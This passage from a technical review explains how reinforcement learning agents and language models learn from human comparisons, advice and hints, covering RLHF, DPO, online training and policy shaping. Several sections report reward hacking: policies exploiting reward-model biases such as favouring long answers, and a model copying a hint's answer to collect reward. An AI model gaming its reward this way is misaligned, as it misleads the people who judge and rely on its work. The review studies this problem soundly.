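Contractors read one or two sentences about each task, then took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. The table shows what the agents learned from people's choices.

| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as learning from the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most, but often worse than with the true reward |
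| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Forward movement on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time |

Nobody had a reward function for the last three tasks. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest. Training on an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 in computing.

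These results are strong evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence of how well it works with ordinary users. Each task had only one run with human feedback, and the researchers gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours. In the game Qbert, the agent trained by contractors never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

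In standard Enduro, where the aim is to overtake other cars, an agent trained on people's choices did better than one trained on the true score with a similar algorithm. An agent that explores at random hardly ever overtakes, so it rarely scores. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent made any progress towards overtaking. Their choices were the agent's only objective, and they also made the task easier to learn.

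Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons against perfectly accurate scores from a program. In the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned from scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in size. Neither was consistently better in the Atari games. The researchers report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but they didn't measure this separately.

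Another test shows why people have to keep comparing clips throughout training. When they made all their comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips showed an agent that had barely learned to play, so they couldn't teach the reward model that a perfect defence wasn't enough.

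### Other behaviour as a choice

Comparisons are only one way people reveal what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose that a program can interpret many kinds of human behaviour, including demonstrations, pushing a robot away and switching it off, as choices between options. The program assumes that the probability of a person choosing an option rises exponentially with the reward it leads to, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

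These kinds of feedback differ in the set of options the person chooses from. In a comparison, she chooses between two clips. In a demonstration, she chooses one way of doing the task from all the ways open to her. When she pushes a robot's arm aside, she chooses the new path over the one the robot was about to take.

Suppose a person switches off the robot with the whining motor, and the program must infer whether she minds the noise. Letting the robot finish is worth 2 to her if she doesn't mind and −1 if she does. Switching it off is worth 0 either way. The same formula as before gives a 12% probability that she would switch it off if she doesn't mind, and 73% if she does. If the program initially assigned equal probability to both possibilities, it should now assign 86% to her minding.

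This makes it possible to combine several kinds of evidence in one reward model. But the program has to account for which options the person was choosing from. For example, someone using an unfamiliar joystick may steer a robot jerkily because she can't steer it smoothly. A program that assumes she could will infer that she prefers jerky movement.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the agent first imitates people's play and then improves using a reward model. As *Leveraging Human Guidance* explains, the reward model learns from comparisons and from the assumption that people's play is always better than the agent's. That assumption is useful at first but becomes false if the agent starts to play better than the people it imitated.

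### What changed for language models

Developers of language models kept the reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula but changed much of the rest. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard sequence, which OpenAI's InstructGPT made well known in 2022. The developer first trains the language model to imitate human-written answers. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to their rankings. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

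This training usually treats a whole answer as one action. The prompt is the state, the model writes an answer, and the attempt ends when the reward model gives it a single score. Researchers call such a one-step problem a bandit, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that RLHF fits this description. With only one step, the agent can't collect reward by going round in a loop. But the score doesn't show which sentences were good or bad, or account for how the answer affects the rest of a conversation.

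Developers also add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Let x be the prompt, y the answer, r(x, y) the reward model's score, π(y | x) the probability that the current model writes y, and π_ref(y | x) the probability that the starting model does. Training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models differ. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best policy under this objective, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

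Suppose there are only two possible answers, A with a score of 2 and B with a score of 1.

| Starting probability of A | Best probability of A if β = 1 | Best probability of A if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |

With a strong penalty, an answer that the starting model rarely produced stays rare even if the reward model gives it a high score. The penalty therefore changes which policy is best, unlike potential-based shaping. Developers accept this because they don't fully trust the reward model, particularly on answers unlike those that people compared. The objective of a chatbot trained this way comes partly from people's choices and partly from the starting model.

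### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If a policy is the best one for some reward, then that reward must be

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It would be very hard to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. The formula then predicts people's choices using only the probabilities that the two language models give to each answer. DPO trains the model to make these predictions as accurate as possible.

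Before training, the model is identical to the starting model, so the predicted preference for every pair is 50%. Suppose β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the answer people preferred and halves that of the other. The difference in implied reward is then 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, and the predicted preference rises to 67%.

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two answers. It would also be 67% if training had halved the preferred answer's probability and cut the other's to an eighth of its earlier value. Both answers would then be less likely than before, and the model would more often write something that nobody had compared. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that no theory shows how much a better DPO fit raises the expected reward.

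DPO's developers call it "RL-free", though it is still RLHF under the broad definition. In its original form, the model learns from a stored list of pairs of answers, as in ordinary supervised learning, and never has to write an answer during training.

### How interactive is it still?

In Christiano's system, people judged what the agent was doing at the time. Most RLHF for language models instead uses a fixed collection of comparisons, according to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The people who made those comparisons don't see and can't correct what the model learned from them unless the developer starts another round. Developers can also collect feedback from the users of a finished chatbot.

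Offline training uses a fixed collection of comparisons. In online training, the current model writes new answers, and a judge compares them as training proceeds. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference training between offline training and full reinforcement learning. Online training can reveal mistakes that don't show up in a fixed collection, because the comparisons cover the model's current answers.

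Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested how much this matters by varying how often the program that wrote the answers received the latest version of the model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, on mathematics problems and, in separate runs, on requests that users had sent to ChatGPT. The program never received an updated model in offline DPO, received one every few updates in semi-online DPO, and received one after every update in online DPO. They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average.

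| Training | Correct answers on Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%), GPT-4 as judge | ArenaHard score, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Math500 consists of mathematics problems, and the other two tests compare answers to open-ended requests. Online training did better than offline training on all three. Updating the answer-writing program every ten steps, rather than at every step, gave most of the benefit, and it lets the computers write many answers in parallel.

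But nobody compared answers during these experiments. A program checked the mathematics, and an existing reward model scored the other answers. "Online" here means only that the answers were fresh. The results show that fresh answers help when judgements are easy to get, but not whether they help enough to justify keeping people available throughout training.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) come closer to answering that question because they counted how many comparisons each method needed. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters offline and in three other ways that used labels more efficiently. The best of these needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training with 200,000. They expect a thousandfold gain in efficiency at a million comparisons, but this estimate extends two fitted curves far beyond their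 data.

Their results also seem to contradict Meta's on one point. Online DPO did as well as GRPO at Meta, but Asghari and colleagues couldn't get competitive results from any method without a separate reward model. The results probably differ because Meta's researchers could label as many answers as they liked. When labels are scarce, a reward model can learn from a few comparisons and then score many unjudged answers. In Asghari's online system, the model generates sixteen answers to each prompt, and the judge compares only two of them.

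Online training generally has an advantage, but *CroCo* (2026), a method for preference training across languages, is a counterexample. In its tests, online DPO did worse than offline DPO when an external reward model supplied the scores. The paper attributes this to the policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases as it trained against live scores on its own changing answers. Offline, the reward model labels the answers once, so the policy can't find new errors to exploit. This doesn't always happen with online training, since Meta's online runs also used an external reward model. The result may depend on how reliable the reward model is for the answers it scores. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online training often gives better results but argues that offline methods remain worth developing.

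### Exploring for informative labels

Online training can only compare answers that the model writes, so nobody can prefer a good approach that it never tries. Researchers therefore have the model explore to get more informative comparisons. This exploration is meant to learn the objective, whereas in other systems the agent already has a goal and people's comparisons only guide what it tries in pursuing it.

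The best method in Asghari's tests is a larger version of Christiano's approach. It uses one reward model with 100 small networks attached, instead of three complete models, and each network makes its own prediction. The method selects the two of sixteen answers to a prompt on which these predictions vary most. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", so choosing between them would show which judgment the person preferred.

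Zhang and colleagues instead change what the model writes. Their method adds a bonus to the DPO objective for answers that differ from the alternatives in ways that past comparisons haven't covered. It describes each pair by a list of numbers taken from inside the language model and tracks how often similar pairs have come up. In the simplest case, with one number per pair and standard settings, the bonus is proportional to 1/√(1 + n) after n similar comparisons, so it falls to half its original size after three comparisons and to a tenth after 99. Zhang and colleagues report that their method consistently did better than earlier ones, including some with other exploration bonuses.

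### Over-optimizing the reward model

A reward model only estimates people's judgement, and a policy trained against it will learn to exploit its errors. Suppose people tend to prefer thorough answers, and the reward model has wrongly learned to add 0.01 for every extra word. An answer with 200 words of padding then scores 2 points more than the same answer without it, so the model predicts that people will prefer the padded answer 88% of the time, even though they might find it tedious. Researchers call it over-optimization when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure stops improving or falls.

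This happened with length in Meta's experiments. When the reward model supplied the scores, answers generally became longer during online and semi-online training, because it gave long answers higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues list three remedies: training a reward model with less of this bias, penalising length during training, or correcting for length when choosing which saved version of the model to keep. They used the last, which is the simplest, but training still rewards longer answers.

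Over-optimization may also partly explain another result. After online training with only the reward model, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, while the AlpacaEval win rate, judged by GPT-4o, rose from 32.0% to 62.8%. Training on ordinary requests could have weakened mathematical skills for other reasons, but anyone who looked only at the win rate would have missed the loss. When training also included mathematics problems with answers that a program could check, accuracy rose to 57.3% and the win rate to 65.6%. Where part of a task has checkable answers, including such problems in training seems a better safeguard than correcting for length afterwards, because nobody needs to know the reward model's biases in advance.

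The penalty for drifting from the starting model also limits over-optimization, since it keeps the policy's answers similar to those people compared. But it discourages good changes as much as bad ones. New human comparisons address the cause more directly by correcting the reward model. If the agent finds a trick, it appears in the next clips, people reject it, and the reward model learns to score it lower. Christiano and colleagues give this as a reason to keep collecting comparisons throughout training.

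A falling score can have causes other than a bad reward model, though. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Learning more slowly delayed the collapse, and a version saved beforehand could be used instead, but both options reduced performance. Their own program compares two answers and subtracts one half from the predicted probability that the first would win. It uses the result to make the policy more or less likely to produce the first answer. Adding a small positive number to this signal each time prevented the collapse. This change leaves the formula for training the reward model as it was, so at least part of the problem probably lay in how the policy was updated.

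### When an AI model is the judge

The Meta and Google DeepMind experiments both used AI judges in place of people. Meta used an open-source reward model called Athene-RM-8B, and Google DeepMind used a simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* says that developers currently train a reward model, sometimes called an AutoRater, on stored human preferences and then use it to rate answers during online training.

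An AI judge avoids several of the problems with live human feedback. It is available at every step and doesn't get tired. Unlike the people who rated the virtual dogs, a fixed reward model also gives an answer the same score however good the previous ones were. But such a judge can't detect that the agent has found a trick, or change its standards when people's wishes change. If it was trained on human choices, people still define the objective, but only through their earlier choices about other answers. If it follows written instructions, the objective depends on whoever wrote them and on how the judge interprets them.

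A fixed judge also makes the same mistakes every time, so an agent can learn to exploit them, whereas different people tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Mistakes that most people share won't cancel out, though, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention the concern that agents may learn to exploit errors in human judgement too.

It therefore matters who does the final evaluation. Asghari and colleagues used the same simulator to supply the training choices and calculate the win rates. Their comparison shows which method learns the simulator's preferences from the fewest choices, but not whether people would like the answers as much, because an answer that exploits a flaw in the simulator would count as a success. Meta's researchers used different models for training and testing, which is a better check, but language models may share biases, such as favouring long answers.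 A small sample of comparisons by people who had no part in the training would be more convincing than either test.

Asghari and colleagues expect some answers to be too complex for people to compare without help. They suggest that an AI model could explain why one answer is better and a person could check the explanation. This may be easier than comparing the answers directly, but the person would depend on the model to point out what matters.

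## Human input that steers exploration

When a task gives no reward until it is finished, an agent that tries actions at random may never earn any. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with two choices, only one of which is right. About one random attempt in a million succeeds (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). At one attempt a second, the first success takes about 12 days on average. With 40 steps, it would take about 35,000 years. Every failed attempt earns 0, so the agent can't learn from it which choices were right.

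A person can improve these odds without changing the reward. If she tells the agent what to do at each step and is right 90% of the time, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Even an adviser who is right only 60% of the time raises the chance to about 1 in 27,000, nearly 40 times the chance with random choices.

When a person steers exploration, the task reward still defines the objective. The person influences only which actions the agent tries, and this doesn't change what an off-policy method such as Q-learning eventually learns, provided the agent keeps exploring.

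### From pointing to giving orders

A person makes the fewest decisions for the agent when she only points at something, as with the guidance clicks in Sophie's Kitchen, which left the choice of action to the robot. A subgoal also lets the agent choose its own actions, but over a longer stretch of the task. If the agent in the 20-step task can recognise that it has reached the right place after step 10, it needs about 1,000 attempts to learn each half, instead of a million to learn the whole task.

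*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes two systems of this kind. In the first, people write a "policy sketch", a list of named subtasks, and the agent learns by itself how to do each one. In the second, which Le and colleagues published in 2018, one part of the agent learns from a person which subgoal to choose, and another part uses Q-learning to find the moves that reach it. On Montezuma's Revenge, a very difficult Atari game, the second system needed much less data than ordinary imitation learning. But the part that learns the moves aims at whatever subgoal it receives, useful or not, so the person is setting its objective even though the game's scoring hasn't changed.

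A person can also rule actions out. If she removes the wrong choice at 5 of the 20 steps, the number of possible sequences falls from about a million to 32,768. Ruling out actions can also prevent damage. In a 2018 system by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched an agent train and blocked catastrophic actions, and a classifier trained on these examples could then do the blocking. But if a person rules out the best action by mistake, the agent can't discover the error.

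With action advice, the person chooses the agent's next action, but trying it once may not teach the agent much. If the right action leads to the reward only half the time, an agent that follows the advice once has a 50% chance of getting no reward. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) had agents choose between exploring, asking for new advice and reusing earlier advice. Agents that could reuse advice did significantly better than those that couldn't.

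The effect of advice also depends on the agent's starting estimates. Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of 10 for every action, and the advised action turns out to be worth 6. Its estimate for that action falls, so the untried actions look better and the agent tries them before repeating the advised one. If it had started with estimates of 0, the advised action would immediately have looked best.

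Action biasing lets the agent weigh the person's opinion against its own at the moment of choice. It picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)

Here Ĥ is the feedback that the program expects from the person, and β sets how much it counts. A new robot whose Q values are all 0 will follow any feedback it gets. Suppose the robot in the corridor has learned that going right from cell 3 is worth 0.9 and going left 0.729, but the person wrongly approves of going left, so Ĥ is 1 for left and 0 for right. With β at 0.1, the robot still goes right. With β at 0.2, it goes left. If the dock's reward were 100 instead of 1, the robot would go right with either setting. The designer has to match β to the size of the rewards, which she may not know in advance.

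People seem to prefer giving an agent advice rather than criticism. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report experiments by Krening and Feigh in which action advice took less training time than critique, produced better agents and gave people a better experience. This fits the evidence from the kitchen experiments that people want to tell an agent what to do next.

### Spending a limited amount of advice

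Nobody can advise an agent at every step for long. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) tested four rules for how a teacher should use a fixed number of pieces of advice. The teachers were trained programs, not people, but Torrey and Taylor chose action advice partly because it could work between people and machines, since teacher and student only need to have the same actions available.

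| Rule | When the teacher gives advice | What the teacher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Early advising | At every step until the budget runs out | A good policy |
| Importance advising | When the choice of action matters a lot | Estimates of each action's value |
| Mistake correcting | When the choice matters and the student is about to get it wrong | The student's intended action |
| Predictive advising | When the choice matters and the teacher expects a mistake | A model that predicts the student's actions |

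To measure how much a choice matters, the teacher subtracts its lowest Q value in that state from its highest. If Pac-Man is next to a ghost, one move might be worth 500 points and another 0, so the state's importance is 500. In an empty passage, the moves might be worth 480 and 470, so the importance is only 10 and the teacher saves its advice.

In Pac-Man, the teachers could give up to 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. The students trained for 1,000 games. Some students used 16 simple features to represent the game, with which an agent could learn to score about 2,600 points. Others used 7 better-designed features, with which an agent could reach about 3,800. When teacher and student had the same features and learning method, early advice helped the students with 16 features but made no significant difference to those with 7. Saving advice for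 important states helped both groups, and correcting mistakes helped more. For the students with 7 features, the best mistake-correcting teacher spread its advice over 100 games.

Predictive advising did better than importance advising in these tests, where it correctly guessed the student's next move about 80% to 85% of the time. It had no advantage in Mountain Car, where about half its guesses were right.

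Weak teachers could also help stronger students. A teacher that scored about 2,600 points helped students that could reach 3,800 learn faster, but only when it corrected or predicted their mistakes. The students later outperformed the teacher because they were learning from the game's score rather than trying to copy its play.

These results probably overstate how well the rules work. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds of importance for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best one, which a person teaching a new agent couldn't do. The teachers also already had accurate values for the task, whereas a person may know that a moment is dangerous without being able to put a number on it. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) treats the decision to advise as a separate task, in which the teacher considers how much of its budget is left.

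### Who should start the exchange

A teacher who saves advice for the right moment has to watch for that moment, and for a human, watching may take more effort than giving the advice. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) therefore measured how many states the teacher had to look at, as well as how well the student did. They again used Pac-Man, with a trained program as the teacher.

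When the teacher watched continuously and corrected important mistakes, students averaged 3,056 points after 200 games with the teacher, compared with 2,688 under the next best method. But watching continuously meant the teacher had to look at about 72,000 states before its budget ran out. When the students chose when to ask for advice, the teacher looked at no more than about 6,400 states, but the students learned less. A beginner can't identify the important states, so it often asks at the wrong time.

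Amir and colleagues then split the decision about when to give advice between the student and the teacher. The student asks for attention when its own estimates suggest that the choice matters, and the teacher then looks at the state and decides whether to advise. If it does, it keeps watching until the student no longer needs help. These students scored about as well as those whose teacher watched continuously, but their teacher looked at about 65,000 states, only 11% fewer, and the teaching was spread over more games. The saving was much larger, about 92,000 states, when the students first practised alone for 300 games instead of 100, because they were better at recognising important moments.

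Asking when uncertain worked worse. The student counted itself as uncertain when its estimates for the available actions were close together, and they are often close because the choice doesn't matter. The teacher would see that it didn't matter and save its advice. Amir and colleagues expect this to depend on the task. In Pac-Man, one wrong move can be fatal, whereas a robot mapping a building can simply turn round, so uncertainty may be a better reason for the robot to ask.

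The effect of advice on exploration was clearest in another of their tests. They first trained students in a version of Pac-Man without power pellets, the items that let Pac-Man eat ghosts for extra points. When the pellets were put back, students without a teacher never learned to use them because they had already learned to ignore them. Students advised by a teacher tried the actions that led to the extra points and improved quickly.

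### Policy shaping

Action biasing needs a conversion rate between a person's approval and the task reward. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) avoids this by treating feedback as evidence about which action is best. Suppose one of two actions is best, and the teacher's feedback is correct 80% of the time. She approves of moving right three times and disapproves once. If moving right is best, the probability of this feedback is 0.8³ × 0.2, or 0.1024. If it isn't, the probability is 0.2³ × 0.8, or 0.0064. The feedback is 16 times as likely if moving right is best. If both actions were equally likely to be best beforehand, the probability that moving right is best is now 16/17, or about 0.94.

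One approval and one disapproval cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts. If C is the teacher's accuracy and Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, then

P(best) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

The agent then multiplies this by its own estimate. Suppose it has learned from reward to give "right" a probability of 0.3. Two net approvals give 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 for "right" and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.04 for "left". After rescaling, "right" has a probability of 0.87. If the agent had started with a probability of 0.01 for "right", the same feedback would have raised it only to 0.14. A confident agent therefore mostly keeps its own estimate, and nobody has to decide how much reward an approval is worth.

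Griffith and colleagues tested their method, Advise, on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. They compared it with action biasing, reward shaping and control sharing, in which the feedback alone sometimes determines the agent's action. The table shows total reward over 300 games, on a scale where 0 means no better than learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum.

| Method | Pac-Man, perfect teacher | Frogger, perfect teacher | Pac-Man, imperfect teacher | Frogger, imperfect teacher |
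|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

The perfect teacher responded to every action and was always right. The imperfect one responded to half the actions and was right 80% of the time. Advise was clearly best with the perfect teacher, but action biasing did better in Pac-Man with the imperfect one. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing gave the feedback too much weight, which pushed the agent harder towards the goal. The rewards added by reward shaping sometimes caused loops. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two cells until the ghost came close.

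The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other methods, because the experimenters tuned them for the perfect teacher and kept the same settings for the imperfect one. But the need to retune them is also the practical argument for Advise, whose only setting is the teacher's accuracy. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, the old settings made the other methods almost useless, because the influence of the feedback faded before the agent had learned much. Advise still helped, because the teacher's accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the game.

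The designer still has to estimate that accuracy. When the true figure was 80%, an agent that assumed 55% learned hardly any faster than one without a teacher. Assuming 100% sped up learning in these games, but it is risky because the formula then gives an action with one net disapproval a probability of 0. The agent never tries that action again, so the teacher has no chance to correct a mistaken disapproval.

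Two of the method's assumptions are doubtful when the teacher is a person. The first is that each state has only one best action, which the experimenters ensured by adding a small penalty to the other actions. The second is that the teacher's mistakes are independent. Cederborg and colleagues, who used policy shaping in their Pac-Man experiment with volunteers, point out that someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. The volunteers' feedback still helped, but only by speeding up learning, because agents without feedback eventually learned to play both boards too.

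Agents in that experiment also learned faster when the program counted silence as approval, even when the volunteers had been told that silence meant disapproval. This may be due more to the recorded moves than to the volunteers. The moves were better than random, so a program that approved of all of them also did better than one that disapproved of all of them.

In a large environment, the agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so it can't keep a separate count for each one. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, trained a neural network to generalise from the feedback instead. In simulation, their method on average matched or outperformed those they compared it with. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) extends policy shaping to guidance in ordinary language.

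### Comparisons that choose where to explore

People's comparisons define the objective in RLHF, but they can also do nothing more than direct a search. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, keep the two roles apart more cleanly than any of the methods above. In their system, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), the designer specifies the goal as a state to reach, such as a stack of blocks in a certain order. The system then repeats four steps:

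1. It shows a person two situations that the robot has already reached, and she picks the one closer to the goal.
2. It fits a model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives every situation reached so far a score for closeness.
3. It picks one of these situations, favouring those with high scores. The robot returns to it and then acts at random for a while.
4. It trains the policy on what the robot did. Wherever the robot ended up, the attempt is a correct example of how to get there, so the program relabels that place as the attempt's goal.

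The last step, called hindsight relabelling, needs neither a reward nor a person. The robot learns to reach places closer and closer to the goal, until it can reach the goal itself. The comparisons determine only which examples the robot collects, and the policy is never trained on them.

Suppose three situations have scores of 0, 1 and 2. With standard settings, the program picks them with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. If people had ranked them in exactly the wrong order, the program would still pick the most promising one 9% of the time, so progress would be slower but wouldn't stop. A designer who trusts the comparisons less can make the probabilities more equal.

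The method is a compromise between two ways of exploring without human input. With hindsight relabelling alone, the robot often explores too little because it keeps returning to places it already knows. A novelty bonus makes it explore too much, including places irrelevant to the task.

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks: navigating four rooms, solving a maze, pushing an object around walls, stacking three blocks, building a small castle and opening three things in a kitchen. A program supplied the comparisons. HuGE eventually did as well as a version that always knew the best place to explore from. It also did better than both novelty-seeking and a system that used the comparisons to train a reward model.

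For the kitchen task, they also asked 109 people in 13 countries to make comparisons through a website, whenever they liked. The researchers suggested that each person make 30 comparisons, which took less than two minutes on average. The 2,678 comparisons therefore took less than four hours of human time. The robot learned faster from them than from the program's comparisons, perhaps because people noticed progress that the program's simple rule missed. The participants were acquaintances of the project's collaborators, so they may have been more careful than paid strangers.

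A real robot arm learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 human comparisons over 20 to 30 hours of practice, and to draw the letter U with 150 comparisons over 6 hours. It started both tasks with five recorded demonstrations. Each comparison took a person a few seconds.

When the researchers deliberately made many of the simulated comparisons wrong, the robot took longer but still found a solution. The four-room task shows why such errors are harder to overcome with a reward model. The goal is in the room next to the starting room, but a wall separates them, and the only route goes through the other two rooms. Someone who judges by straight-line distance will prefer a spot right against the wall. An agent that treats that preference as a reward will go there and stay, while HuGE will waste time on frequent visits there but also keep exploring from other places.

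This robustness has limits. The robot eventually finds the goal only if it has enough time, and a misunderstanding shared by all the annotators would slow it down more than random mistakes do. Hindsight relabelling can show that a route works but not that it is the shortest. The method also suits only tasks defined by reaching a particular state. It couldn't teach a car to drive considerately, for example, because no end state defines considerate driving.

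### Advice from people who aren't sure

An adviser who isn't sure can simply keep quiet, but her guess may still be useful early on, when the agent knows nothing. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, let her express how uncertain she is. They use subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. The three add up to 1. To turn an opinion into a probability, the program calculates

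P = b + a × u

Here a is the base rate, the probability before anyone gives an opinion. With four possible moves, it is 0.25. If the adviser is certain that moving right is bad, d is 1 and the probability is 0. If she is half sure, d and u are both 0.5, and the probability is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. If she has no idea, u is 1 and the probability stays at 0.25. If she had to express her ignorance as a probability of 50%, she would accidentally double the chance that the agent moves right.

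The program then combines this with the agent's policy. In their example, a car crosses a frozen lake with holes in it, and the adviser rates individual cells from −2 to 2. The program calculates her uncertainty for her from her distance to the cell, on the assumption that people know more about what is near them. This is reasonable on a lake, but in other tasks a designer would have to find a substitute for distance.

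Dagenais and David report that advice improved learning with both simulated and human advisers, even when it was uncertain. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) apply the method to the software engineering problem of finding long sequences of changes that turn one model of a system into another. They argue that an early guess can be more useful than advice that is certain but late. They again illustrate the method with the frozen lake, so it is less clear how well engineers could give such ratings for a real design, whose intermediate states they may not be able to picture.

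### Hints for language models

Language models can run into the 20-step problem when they train on hard problems with checkable answers, such as math problems. A program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares each answer's score with its group's average, so if the model writes sixteen answers and all of them are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, more than 99.8% of its groups will contain no correct answer.

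A hint, such as a useful theorem or the first part of a solution, can help the model reach a first success. If a hint raises the chance of a correct answer to one in four, 99% of groups of attempts will contain at least one. Suppose a written solution has 20 steps, each with two choices. A developer can give the model the first 17 steps, which leaves only eight ways to finish. Once the model has learned the last three steps, the developer gives it the first 16, so it has only one new choice to learn. By working backwards like this, the model can learn the whole solution without guessing more than a few steps at a time.

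The hint steers exploration as long as the checker alone decides what earns a reward. If the developer also trains the model to reproduce the hint's text, the hint becomes a demonstration. If a person wrote the solution, for example for a textbook, that person has guided the model's exploration, though before training and perhaps without knowing it. If another language model wrote the hint, it still steers exploration, but no person has guided the model on that problem, so this isn't interactive reinforcement learning unless people contribute in some other way.

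If a hint gives away the final answer, the model can copy it and earn full reward without solving the problem. A model that succeeds with a hint may also fail without one, because the hint changes the prompt the model starts from. The developer therefore has to shorten the hints during training or mix in problems without them, and has to measure progress on problems without hints.

### Bad advice, dependence and narrow exploration

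Bad advice can be worse than none. In the 20-step task, following an adviser who is right only 40% of the time reduces the chance of success from one in a million to about one in 90 million. An adviser who is right at 19 steps but always wrong at the remaining one does more damage, because an agent that always obeys her will never succeed.

Letting the agent ignore its adviser now and then is a simple remedy here too. If it chooses at random at one step in ten, it makes the right choice 95% of the time at the 19 steps where she is right, and 5% of the time at the step where she is wrong. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, or about one in 53. Her advice is still very useful, even though an agent that always followed it would never succeed.

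Policy shaping handles scattered mistakes better than repeated ones. If a teacher's assumed accuracy is 80% and she disapproves of the best action ten more times than she approves of it, the formula puts the odds against that action at about a million to one. An agent that had learned from reward to choose it 99.9% of the time would then choose it only 0.1% of the time. The reward-based estimates may still be correct, so a designer can undo the damage by leaving out the feedback after training. Comparing the agent's performance with and without the feedback would also show whether the teacher is still helping.

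An agent may come to depend on advice because it has only practised in situations that the advice led to. Once the adviser is gone, a mistake can put the agent in a situation it hasn't learned to handle. To check for this, Torrey and Taylor regularly paused training and tested the student agents without a teacher, so their results measure what the students had learned rather than how well they followed advice. Limiting the amount of advice also helps, since the student has to act alone once it runs out.

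Good advice can also narrow exploration. Cederborg and colleagues cite Thomaz and Breazeal's finding that robots learning with human guidance developed more focused but less diverse skills. This is an advantage if the task stays the same, but if it changes, a robot that has explored more widely may already have learned something useful. Advisers who accept several good solutions narrow the search less than those who accept only one, as the simulated Pac-Man teacher did. In the kitchen experiment with HuGE, comparisons from 109 people gave better results than 1,670 comparisons from four people, though the larger group also supplied more comparisons.

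## Human input that speeds up learning of a given task

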